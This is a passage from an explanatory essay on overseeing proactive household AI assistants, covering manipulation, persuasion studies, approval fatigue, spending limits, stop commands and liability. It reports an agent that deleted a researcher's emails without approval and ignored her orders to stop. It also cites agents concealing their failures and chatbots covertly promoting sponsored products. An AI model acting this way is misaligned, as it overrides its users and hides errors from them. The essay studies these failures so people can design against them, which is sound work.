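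In other ways, supervising the assistant in the kitchen is easier. The man knows what he wants better than anyone, whereas the beginners in the experiment were supervising code they only half understood. Most household mistakes also do little harm. If the assistant orders the wrong milk, the family can drink it or buy some more. And he will notice many errors later without having checked for them, when the milk arrives or the dentist's receptionist can't find the booking, which gives him a reason to check more.

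This correction works poorly for omissions. If the assistant decides that an invitation isn't worth mentioning, no delivery will arrive to reveal the mistake. It also comes too late for errors that are hard to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample of agents' work were irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. Sending messages is one of the main things people want a household assistant to do, so the share at home could well be higher. At 40 actions a day, even 0.8 per cent would mean about one irreversible action every three days.

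Stopping the assistant in time may also be difficult. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. She noticed the deletions, but someone using a speaker might not, because it makes no sound when it deletes emails unless its designer has added one.

None of these studies followed a talking assistant in a home for long enough to show whether people stop listening to its reports. It is still unknown how many silent errors such a device makes in an ordinary month, how many of them people discover without checking, and how long a family stays more careful after discovering one. Researchers could find out by recording everything the assistant does for six months, reviewing the record with the household afterwards, and counting the errors nobody had noticed. They would have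 to withhold the study's purpose until the end, because people who know the researchers are counting missed errors will probably look for them.

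## Does the assistant weaken a person's control over their own choices?

Over six months, an assistant could change what a family eats without making an error. Suppose that in January a man asks it to keep the kitchen stocked, and it reorders milk, pasta and coffee as they run low. In March it replaces the family's usual coffee with another brand. By June, having heard him mention his cholesterol, it has halved the red meat and added fish and lentils instead. Nobody has complained about any delivery, and it is hard to say when he stopped deciding what the family eats, or whether he did.

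### Different routes to the same coffee

The man *delegates* a choice when he knowingly hands it over, as he did with the milk. The assistant *persuades* him when it changes his mind with reasons he can weigh, such as the fact that another coffee costs $2 less. It *manipulates* him when it gets him to agree to the same coffee through an influence he isn't aware of. For example, it might raise the subject only late in the evening, because he usually says yes when he is tired. He may also *lose the habit or skill of choosing*, so that after a year he can no longer plan a week of meals. These can overlap, since a person can lose a skill through delegation that he fully understood.

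Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion and even coercion leave a person aware of the influence, so a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint can explain why he did it. A victim of manipulation can't, because he acted on someone else's reasons while taking them for his own. Influence can be manipulative even when it is good for him. Friends who wave a martini at someone trying not to drink tempt him openly, and the decision remains his. But they manipulate him if they secretly arrange for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink. By that standard, an assistant that recommends lentils and deliberately doesn't mention steak manipulates its user, even if the choice helps him live longer.

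The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too vague, since few people know the psychology behind a frightening picture on a cigarette packet. Susser and colleagues answer that people don't need to know it. People rely on reasonable assumptions, such as that health officials want to discourage smoking, and an influence is hidden if it makes such an assumption false. The picture would be a hidden influence if alcohol companies had bribed officials to use it, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. The man in the kitchen likewise doesn't need to understand how the software ranks coffees. He assumes that it chooses for his benefit, and if the roaster paid for the switch, that assumption is false and the influence is hidden.

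Susser and colleagues also think manipulation has to be intentional, a condition that fits trained software less well. A program that tries suggestions at different hours and repeats whatever works might settle on late evening without anyone at the company having planned it. Some philosophers would still call this manipulation, because they think carelessness about whether a person has good reasons is enough. That view seems right here. A company that rewards its software for accepted suggestions, and never asks why people accept them, is responsible for what the software learns.

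### A cafeteria that rearranges itself

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define a *nudge* as something that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake nudges everyone in the queue in the same way. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2017) describes software that can rearrange the choices for each person as they go along. She compares a speed hump, which slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle, with Google Maps, which gives each driver separate directions and works out new ones if the driver ignores them. The app also uses general traffic data, and its maker can reuse the data it collects.

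If the man turns down lentils on Monday, an assistant could suggest a chickpea curry on Thursday, when his calendar shows he will be home late. Yeung was writing about software that guides a decision and set aside software that makes it. A grocery agent can move from guiding decisions to making them without telling him. It might ask before buying coffee in March, then buy fish in June without asking. He would then have no decision for the software to influence, though he could still send the fish back.

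The worry about ambient assistants is that a company could use them to shift millions of people's choices in its own favour without their knowing. This could happen if the assistant chooses when to offer options and which ones to offer, it has learned people's habits and moods, its provider may gain from what they choose, and they can't easily notice the influence. The assistant's control over timing and options comes mainly from acting without being asked, though the lack of a screen adds to it because spoken options are hard to compare. Its knowledge of moods depends on its sensors, and the provider's motives have nothing to do with the device.

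### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers chose a random fifth of the titles to be sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others typed to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books. The detection score below is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero.

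| Promotion of the sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Higher place in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Instructions to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced 20 per cent, so the order of the options made little difference, but what the chatbot said about them had a large effect. Only 22.3 per cent of the people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias. Concealing the influence made it harder to detect but also reduced sponsored choices by a third.

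The result for labels is awkward for a theory that emphasizes hidden influence so heavily. A labelled promotion is much closer to open persuasion, yet the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant. Susser and colleagues could reply that many people seem to have overlooked what the label meant, so the influence remained hidden from them. Either way, telling people about an influence protects them less than one might hope.

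However, the readers didn't care much about their books. Between 61 and 70 per cent took a dollar instead when offered one. People would probably be harder to steer on something they cared about more, so the experiment is better evidence about the coffee than about the diet. Most of those who had kept their book also stood by it after learning about the sponsorship. The chatbot wasn't proactive and didn't use speech, and people could see pictures of the books while using it.

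### Moods and voices

There is less evidence that an assistant can exploit someone's mood. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked aloud with a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset while it argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. Before they knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when sensing was on. Even after learning about the sensing, one participant "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

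But whenever the chatbot got the measurements, it also got instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. In the other conversations, it got neither. It asked fewer questions when it had both, which may have made it sound more confident. A version with the same instructions and invented heart rates might have done just as well. Wei and colleagues also cite large studies in which tailoring political messages to individuals added little to a good general argument. An assistant with a good argument may not need to know that a person is tired to persuade them.

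An assistant can also persuade people without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people to rate, on an 11-point scale, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. About three quarters of them then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while the rest only recorded their views. When the model was instructed to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points in that direction compared with those of people who had no conversation. When it was instructed to maintain the opposite, they moved 0.38 points the other way. When it was assigned no stance, opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". People found the three versions about equally persuasive, so their impressions were a poor guide to how much their opinions had changed.

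The study tested a reactive voice system and had no text version for comparison, so it can't show whether the voice itself had any effect. The change may also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of text chats about politics remained a month later. A kitchen assistant could suggest lentils again every week, however, which might renew the effect.

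Hearing someone disagree with an AI assistant may help people resist its persuasion. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI argued for a change in eating habits while some participants watched a second AI respond. After an icebreaker, people's attitudes changed by 0.625 points more if the second AI gave in than if it held out. People with no second AI also changed by 0.358 points more than those who watched one hold out, which suggests that a dissenter makes agreement less likely. A family member who disagrees with an assistant's suggestion may do more to protect a person's independent judgment than a "Sponsored" label.

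### What Amazon, Meta and OpenAI could gain

Amazon has the most to gain from influencing which coffee the family buys. It sells groceries, owns food brands and charges other companies for prominent placement in its store. Its Alexa+ assistant comes with Prime, a membership that also encourages people to buy from Amazon. In 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that advertising could eventually play a role in Alexa+ conversations.

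Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and in December 2025 it began using conversations with its Meta AI chatbot to personalise advertisements in most countries. Muse is free to download, and advertising or a commission on purchases would be obvious ways to fund it. OpenAI seems to have less of a conflict of interest because people get Dots through a subscription, but in early 2026 it started testing advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT. It said the advertisements would not affect the answers. The checkout service it introduced in 2025 also charged merchants a fee. Salvi and colleagues note that AI companies' costs give them a strong reason to sell placement, and that some in the industry had earlier called advertising in chat a "last resort".

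These motives don't prove that any of the three assistants picks groceries for money, but a small bias would be profitable and hard to spot. Suppose an assistant serves ten million households, and one in 20 accepts a coffee that costs $1 more a month. Each of these 500,000 households would pay an extra $12 a year, too little for most people to investigate, but the total would be $6 million a year. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that the deeper harm is to people's autonomy rather than their finances. That seems too strong for an extra $12 a year for coffee, but it would be fair if the assistant were choosing the family's diet to suit a food company.

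A subscription removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the company still does better if its customers feel they can't manage without the assistant.

### The case for letting the assistant choose

Defenders of delegation can point out that the supermarket was already influencing the man's choices. Brands paid for the best shelves, and the chocolate sat by the till at his son's eye level. An assistant that works from a list spares him those pressures. Susser and colleagues themselves adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an autonomous person is only "part author" of his life, because other people always influence him. Many adults also eat whatever their husband or wife buys without being thought to have lost control of their lives.

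On this view, people are autonomous if they set their own goals, even if they don't carry out every step themselves. If the man says he wants to spend at most $150 a week and eat less red meat, the assistant may follow his wishes more faithfully than he would when shopping hungry at six in the evening. He gains control by deciding in advance instead of at the time when he decides worst.

For some people the gain is much larger. A woman who can't read labels or carry shopping may depend on a carer who comes on Tuesdays and buys whatever is quickest. If she can tell an assistant that she wants dark rye bread, and change her mind on Wednesday, she has more say over her own life, even though she still doesn't do the shopping herself. An exhausted parent benefits in a smaller way. Several participants in the *ProAgent* study welcomed its unprompted food suggestions because they often struggled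 to decide what to eat.

Experiments with proactive assistants on screens offer some support. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes an assistant that offered to change what people saw in a content feed. People felt as much in control when the assistant started the conversation as when they started it themselves. The assistant made observations ("Your feed is 70% food") instead of giving advice, and changed nothing until the person clicked. In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), unrequested suggestions did not reduce writers' sense that the text was theirs, although one writer felt that "my territory was invaded". The researchers think people may reject such suggestions easily because they put no effort into asking for them.

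However, feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) cites research in which controls that had no effect on a system still made people feel more powerful. Both experiments also tested suggestions that people could ignore. An order that goes through unless somebody objects is different, because doing nothing means accepting it.

A person stays in control of choices the assistant makes for them only if it serves their own goals rather than its provider's, and they can find out what it changed and reverse it. Reordering milk easily meets these conditions. Switching to a cheaper coffee meets them if the lower price was the real reason for the switch and the person can get the old coffee back by asking. Even then, the assistant may have wrongly assumed that any coffee would do, since the person might buy the old one because a friend roasts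 it.

The diet is harder because eating less red meat is itself a goal. If the man set it, choosing lentils for him is ordinary delegation. If the assistant inferred it from one remark about cholesterol, it has chosen a goal for him, and nobody can defend the change by saying he still sets the goals. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cites earlier work in which proactive systems preserved people's agency better when they asked, confirmed or explained before acting. For the diet, that would mean one conversation about what he wants to eat, which is much less trouble than asking him about every meal.

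### What people hand over to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. They call a person *disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to someone doesn't count by itself. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, could seldom tell from a transcript what a person valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using another Claude model as the judge.

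Claude showed severe potential to distort someone's beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential to distort value judgements or actions even less often. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those on health and wellness, but in under 1 per cent of those on software. The criteria exclude help with low-stakes tasks, so reordering milk would not have counted, though a conversation about diet might have.

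About one conversation in 5,500 showed signs that the person had already acted against their values. Some people had sent partners or relatives messages in Claude's words and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

A rate per conversation can mislead, because people have many conversations. If someone talked to Claude once a day and the 0.076 per cent risk were the same for everyone, they would have a 24 per cent chance of at least one severe case in a year. But the risk is surely concentrated among fewer people. The researchers found it was higher among those who were in distress, attached to the chatbot or dependent on it.

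People gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more thumbs-up ratings than average. They were much less positive when there were signs that they had acted against their values, often because they had come to regret it. A company that trains its assistant on approval might therefore reward disempowering answers until customers notice the harm. But when Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's models of human preferences to select the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering ones neither rose nor fell much. The training signal may therefore be less harmful than the raw ratings suggest.

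Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that people started with a chatbot, and in most of the worrying ones the user had asked to be told what to do or think. An ambient assistant can offer an answer before its owner has thought of the question. Most of its work may also be routine, such as reminders to buy milk or see the dentist, which would make the average conversation safer. We can't tell from the study's figures which effect is larger. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it would have missed a gradual change, such as a shift in someone's diet over six months.

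### Forgetting how to shop

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The man could forget the price of pasta without becoming less free. It would matter more if he no longer knew enough to judge whether the new diet suited him, or to notice that the assistant had started to favour one shop.

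Direct evidence about everyday choices is scarce, because the research on skill loss that Mitchell and colleagues review mostly concerns work and study. However, Sharma and colleagues found people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations showing moderate or severe dependence involved people who had no working support from family, friends or professionals. Some of them may have relied on Claude because they were already struggling, so the study doesn't show that Claude made them dependent.

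Even plain reordering can narrow a person's choices. An assistant that buys what the family bought last month gives them no chance to try an unfamiliar cheese and find that they like it. A proactive assistant could instead widen their choices. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* raises the possibility that unrequested suggestions broaden a writer's ideas, because people who write their own requests tend to get back more of what they already had in mind. An assistant that occasionally added an unfamiliar cheese to the order might do the same for the family, provided that nobody had paid for it to be included.

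Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about people who start using AI for a task before they have learned to do it themselves. The man shopped for twenty years before he bought the speaker, and could probably relearn the skill within a few weeks. His son may leave home without ever having planned a meal or compared prices.

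## Which designs and rules keep the user in charge?

A family that has forgotten how to plan its meals can still control what the assistant buys, as long as someone hears about expensive orders in time and can cancel them. Designers have seven main tools for keeping users in control, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| What goes wrong | What could help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
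| The assistant speaks or acts too often | A setting for how much initiative it takes | Indirect, from experiments with programmers |
| It makes a costly or permanent mistake | Approval beforehand | Mixed, because people approve nearly everything |
| One mistake leads to a large loss | Limits on spending and accounts | Simple arithmetic, but no household trials |
| The owner notices a mistake too late | A period for undoing it | Promising tests with coding agents |
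| The owner doesn't know what it did | A readable record | Faster checking, but no clear gain in accuracy |
| Nobody reads the record | A scheduled review | None from homes |
| It carries on after someone objects | A stop command | One well-known failure, but no trials |

These failures come mainly from proactivity and from the assistant's power to act, so they also affect agents on phones. Without a screen, approvals and records are harder to use.

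### Turning the initiative up or down

Like Horvitz's LookOut, Muse lets users adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. A single setting is probably too crude. The man in the kitchen might want to hear about every clash in his diary but not want the assistant to move anything without asking, so he needs separate settings for speaking and acting.

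No trial seems to have tested such a dial in homes. The closest evidence is the experiment in which students preferred the programming assistants that interrupted less. Their preference suggests that the assistant should start out quiet, and the starting setting matters because most people never change it.

An assistant can also learn from dismissals, but a user may dismiss a reminder only because he is busy. Suppose he values his reminders but dismisses 30 per cent of them for this reason. If each dismissal is independent of the others, he has about an 86 per cent chance of dismissing three in a row within 100 reminders. An assistant that drops a type of reminder after three dismissals would therefore probably drop one he wants, and he wouldn't notice it was gone. It would do better to apply each dismissal only to that moment and to ask before making a lasting change. *Smart Glasses for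 Ubiquitous Computing* lists proactive assistance under human control among its seven directions for research.

### When is a question worth asking?

Asking for approval prevents a mistake only if the user catches it. Let p be the chance that the assistant is about to make an error, L the loss if the error goes through, d the chance that the user catches the error when asked, and c the cost of asking, in time and patience. If the assistant doesn't ask, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the user pays c every time and still suffers the errors he misses, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Asking is better when

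c + p(1 − d)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × L × d > c

Suppose the assistant gets 1 per cent of purchases wrong, the user catches half of the errors he is asked about, and each question takes 36 seconds of his time, which costs 20 cents at $20 an hour. If a wrong purchase would lose him $200, asking saves him an average of 0.01 × 200 × 0.5 = $1.00, five times what it costs. For a $5 loss, it saves 2.5 cents. Asking is worth the cost when a wrong purchase would lose him more than $40.

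If approval fatigue cuts d to 5 per cent, the value of asking about the $200 loss falls to 10 cents, which is too little to justify the question. The break-even loss rises to $400. A d of 5 per cent is realistic because it matches the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command late in a session.

Unimportant questions therefore make the important ones less useful. For example, an assistant might take 40 actions in a day, one that could lose the user $200 and 39 that could lose $5 each. If it asks only about the first and the user stays alert, the question saves the user 80 cents after its cost. If it asks about all 40 and d drops to 5 per cent, the questions prevent about 20 cents of losses and cost $8.

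Asking the user about a cheap purchase can still be worthwhile if the assistant is uncertain. With d at 50 per cent, asking about a possible $5 loss becomes worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 8 per cent. But the assistant has to estimate that chance itself, and its estimate may be far too low when it has misheard "Thursday" as "Tuesday".

The formula also leaves out decisions that people want to make themselves. The man might want a say in his family's diet even if the assistant would choose perfectly. L is also hard to express in dollars when the loss is a sister's hurt feelings over a badly worded email.

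*When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a model for deciding where to put checks within a long task. If an agent makes a mistake in the third of ten steps and the user checks only at the end, it may have to redo eight steps. A check after the fifth step would cut that to three. The model calculates which checkpoints minimise the total time people spend checking the work and finding and repairing errors. In a test with 48 people, 81 per cent preferred its checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14 per cent less time.

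That is good evidence for checking partway through a task, but the model measures time, which makes sense when the agent can redo its work. When a step can't be undone, such as emailing the sister, the size of the loss matters more than the repair time, so the assistant should ask just before that step, even if an earlier check would be more efficient.

### Limits on money and accounts

A spending limit works even when nobody is listening. It also limits the loss if the assistant follows a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in an email or web page for the model to follow.

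As a starting point, the break-even calculation above would let the assistant buy things under $40 without asking. It would also need a weekly limit, because twenty mistaken purchases of $35 add up to $700. A limit of $150 would cap each week's losses at that amount, however many mistakes the software made.

The assistant is a poor choice to enforce the limit because it may be the part that has gone wrong. An article in Fortune (2026) proposes attaching the user's rule to the order as a digitally signed record, which the retailer would check at checkout. A ban on buying would then stop a purchase even if the assistant had wider access to the account, and the original limit would still apply if the assistant passed the job to another agent. This division of labour seems sensible, but it requires many retailers to adopt the same system, whereas a bank card with a low limit already provides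 some of the same protection.

Limits on account access work the same way. An assistant that can read email but not send it can't send anyone an offensive message, but it also can't reply to the school. Yan's experiment suggests that requiring the assistant to ask first helps only if the owner pays attention when it later asks, while a ban doesn't depend on the owner's attention.

Who is speaking also matters on a shared speaker. Around the start of 2017, a six-year-old in Texas got a dollhouse and several pounds of biscuits by asking her family's Echo for them. Amazon lets owners require a spoken code for purchases, but a child can overhear it. Recognising the owner's voice is more convenient, though voice cloning makes it less secure.

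### Time to change one's mind

Being able to undo a mistake reduces L, so the assistant can ask less often. Suppose it buys a $200 coffee machine by mistake, and returning it would cost $10 in time and postage. If the man has an 80 per cent chance of noticing within the return period, the expected loss falls to $48 (0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 10). With p at 1 per cent and d at 50 per cent, a question is then worth 24 cents, barely more than its cost. If he has a 90 per cent chance of noticing, a question is worth less than 15 cents, and the assistant should buy the machine and tell him.

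The best evidence comes from coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them and lets the agent go back to an earlier version. The agent corrected its own mistake in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still review and reverse all the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer responses from the user than the usual set-up, with about the same success rate.

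Files are unusually easy to restore. A household assistant's actions often affect other people, who may have made other plans by the time it tries to reverse them. It can put the dentist appointment back only if the old slot is still free. The nearest equivalent to undoing an email is a delay before sending, and Gmail already offers one of up to 30 seconds. An assistant could hold its less urgent messages until the evening, when the man has time to hear them. Holding a booking is riskier because another patient may take the slot.

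### Records and a weekly review

A record is most useful when it comes from the software that carried out the actions, because a language model's own summary may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, and they recommend comparing a model's summaries with the raw log. For the dentist appointment, a useful entry would show the old and new times, the remark that prompted the change and a button to undo it.

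Better records don't guarantee better checking, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found with its improved display. Users still need a record when something has gone wrong, because without one they may not know whom to call.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related actions in batches. This suits a household, since the man can see that only one action was necessary if he hears together that the assistant moved the dentist appointment and asked his sister to fetch the boy. But at 40 actions a day, a weekly review would cover 280 actions, about three of them wrong if the error rate is 1 per cent. A nine-word report on each would take about 17 minutes to hear. The man could skim the list on a screen in a few minutes, especially if the assistant put the expensive and unusual actions first.

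Users should be able to undo the assistant's actions for at least as long as the gap between reviews. If a user can reverse actions for only two days but reviews them once a week, about 29 per cent of the week's errors will still be reversible at the review, assuming errors are spread evenly. A monthly review would suit slower changes, such as a gradual shift in what a family eats. No study seems to have tested whether households keep up such reviews, and many would probably stop after a few uneventful weeks.

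### An agent that wouldn't stop

The inbox deletion that Yan recounts happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. By her account, she asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But her real inbox contained so much text that the software had to condense the earlier conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait. She used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it kept deleting emails, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

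Yue knew far more about agents than most customers do, and she noticed the problem while it was happening. One incident can't show how often such failures occur, but this one shows two weaknesses in the design. First, her instruction to wait was a sentence in a conversation, which the software could lose. A permission setting outside the model would have stayed in place. Second, her orders to stop were messages that the model had to interpret. A reliable stop command should go to the surrounding software, which can cancel the task and withdraw the agent's access to the email account regardless of the model's response.

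On a smart speaker, "stop" could mean "stop talking", "stop this task" or "stop everything", and the microphones might miss it over a running tap. Muting or unplugging the speaker may not stop the agent, because an agent in a data centre can carry on without it. The safest response to an unclear "stop" is to pause everything and then ask what the person meant. Anyone in the house, including a visitor, should be able to give the command, but only the owner should be able to restart the work.

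Stopping halfway can also do damage. If the assistant has cancelled Thursday's appointment but not yet booked Friday's, stopping immediately leaves the man with neither. The assistant should book the new appointment first if the dentist allows it.

Limiting how fast an agent can act would help people who can't react immediately. An agent that deletes five emails a second would delete 200 in the 40 seconds it might take someone to reach a computer. If it could delete only ten a minute without fresh approval, it would delete about seven in that time.

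### What Muse and Dots offer

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, checks with its owner before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It shows a full record of what it has done and plans to do. Owners choose which apps it can use, and can let it read email without letting it send any. They can tell it to forget specific facts. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that owners can limit a permission to one task or service.

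A separate agent called Sentinel controls Muse's internet access and can allow an action, block it or refer it to the owner. According to SiliconANGLE, it decides by looking for an existing policy that authorises the action. Keeping this check separate from Muse is a good design because Muse could lose an instruction without Sentinel losing the policy. But if the man has let Muse manage his calendar, moving an event to the wrong Friday may still look authorised.

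Muse can pay through Link, a Stripe payment service that creates single-use card numbers. This protects the real card details from thieves but doesn't stop Muse from buying the wrong thing. Link's free returns on eligible purchases are more useful for fixing that mistake. Meta's announcement doesn't mention a spending cap, an undo period for other actions or a stop command, and it gives no figure for how often Sentinel lets a harmful action through.

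OpenAI gives Dots a similar set of controls. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes permissions and approvals, and the company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds "Custom Rules", in which owners set their preferences, and a separate check before a Dot acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its owner recently bought is now $300 cheaper, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. A mistaken request would do the owner very little harm, so under the approval formula alone, the Dot would send it without asking. But the Dot is writing to the shop in the owner's name, and many people would want to know first.

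According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the general settings for connected apps control how ChatGPT uses an account but don't change its access to that account. Someone who wants to be certain that ChatGPT can't send email should therefore disconnect the account or withdraw the permission at the email provider.

According to OpenAI's help pages, its separate ChatGPT agent has a page where users can pause or delete recurring tasks, and a "watch mode" in which they supervise the work as it happens. Both need a screen, as do most of the controls in Muse and Dots, including Muse's record of past and planned actions.

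Owners can also give up these protections. Siegler considers permission essential, but he notes that many early adopters already let their agents do some tasks automatically, and he expects this to spread.

### Does confirming on a phone defeat the purpose?

The obvious way to keep the user of a screenless assistant in charge is to send important decisions to their phone, but this makes them rely on a screen again. Liu and colleagues considered a synchronised phone for VisionClaw because people in both of their studies wanted more feedback so that they could review, correct or interrupt the work. They warn that a phone "reintroduces screen dependency" and undermines the hands-free experience. They prefer small visual cues in augmented-reality glasses, partly because constant spoken updates would demand too much attention, but these cues also require a display.

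The dilemma is real but less serious than it first appears. If one action in 100 needs a careful look, the owner of an assistant that takes 40 actions a day would need to check a screen about three times a week, far less often than most people use their phones now. The bigger danger is still that he will be tempted to read the football news while he is there, though a confirmation that opens on the lock screen and closes after he answers would reduce that temptation.

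A small display used only for the assistant's work would let the user avoid the phone altogether. A display like one of Weiser's "tabs" on the fridge could show the old appointment beside the new one without offering any videos. The home would no longer be screenless, but it would keep most of the calm that removing screens was meant to provide.

### Borrowing remedies from the workplace

Mitchell and colleagues collect many other remedies, mostly from research on automation and human-computer interaction. One is to have people record their own view before they see the software's recommendation, so the recommendation doesn't anchor their judgement. The man could say which days suit him before the assistant proposes Friday. This would be sensible for a holiday or a medical decision, but for milk it would take him longer than placing the order himself.

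A more inventive remedy is the *canary*, a known error that the system plants to see whether the overseer catches it. The share of canaries that people catch is an estimate of d, the number most needed for the approval formula. If the man caught only one in 20, the assistant could stop asking for approvals that weren't protecting him and rely more on limits and delays. The planted errors would have to be harmless, and the assistant would have to disclose each one immediately, or he might go to the dentist on the wrong day. Some families would also dislike being tested this way.

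The software could instead watch for signs of inattention, such as approvals that get faster as the decisions get harder. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measurement without paying more attention. Home use adds another problem, because a record of when someone says yes without thinking would be very valuable to a company that wants to sell them something. Such data should stay on the device, and the sales side of the business should never have access to it.

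The researchers don't think any single remedy is enough, and some of their proposals are new and untested. They cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. A company that added useful friction could therefore lose customers to one that didn't, which is a reason to consider requiring such friction by law.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much, and interpret the output correctly. People must also be able to ignore or reverse what a system does, and to stop it safely with a button or similar control.

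Most high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

Most household assistants will remain outside Article 14 even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, and doesn't include shopping or rescheduling appointments. AI in a physical product can also count as high-risk, but generally only if the product needs an outside safety assessment, which an ordinary speaker doesn't. An assistant designed to infer emotions from its owner's voice could be an exception, because the list includes emotion recognition. The Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems also don't apply to someone using one privately at home.

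Extending Article 14 to assistants that can spend money would be reasonable, but it might achieve less than its supporters hope. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the frameworks' requirements at each decision. The owner of a speaker with a stop command, a complete log and clear instructions might still say "fine" to everything. Regulators would achieve more by requiring tests of how many planted errors ordinary users catch, or a default spending limit that works without users' attention.

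### Who pays for the wrong coffee machine?

In the United States, the man would probably have to pay the shop. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated software can form a contract that no person has reviewed. The law generally treats such software as the tool of whoever uses it. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a bank could argue that the man authorised the assistant when he gave it the card. The Act also lets people escape some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's automated system. Its drafters had in mind a customer who types 11 instead of 1, and it is unclear whether the rule would cover an error by the customer's own software.

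Regulators can act if a company's design leads to charges that customers never agreed to. In 2016 a US judge found Amazon liable for billing parents, without their informed consent, for purchases their children made in apps. A company whose speaker accepts "fine" from anyone in the room as approval for a purchase might face a similar complaint.

Consumers in the EU have a simpler remedy, because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 2026, sellers have had to provide a clear way to do this on their websites. The man could return the coffee machine, though he might have to pay the postage. But the right to cancel doesn't cover fresh fish or a hotel room booked for a particular date, which are typical of what an assistant would buy.

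New EU product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, so someone whose assistant destroyed their family photographs could claim for the cost of recovering them. They don't cover an unwanted purchase by itself, because the only loss is money.

There is a good case for making the assistant's maker pay for clear mistakes. It can reduce errors for millions of customers at once, while each customer can only check the assistant's actions more, which the evidence suggests people do badly. A company that had to refund wrong purchases would also have a strong reason to add spending limits and undo periods. The main objection is that some people would blame the software for purchases they made and later regretted. A reliable record of who said what would settle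 many of those disputes, but the company would have to keep it for as long as customers could claim a refund, and it might include the voices of anyone else in the room.
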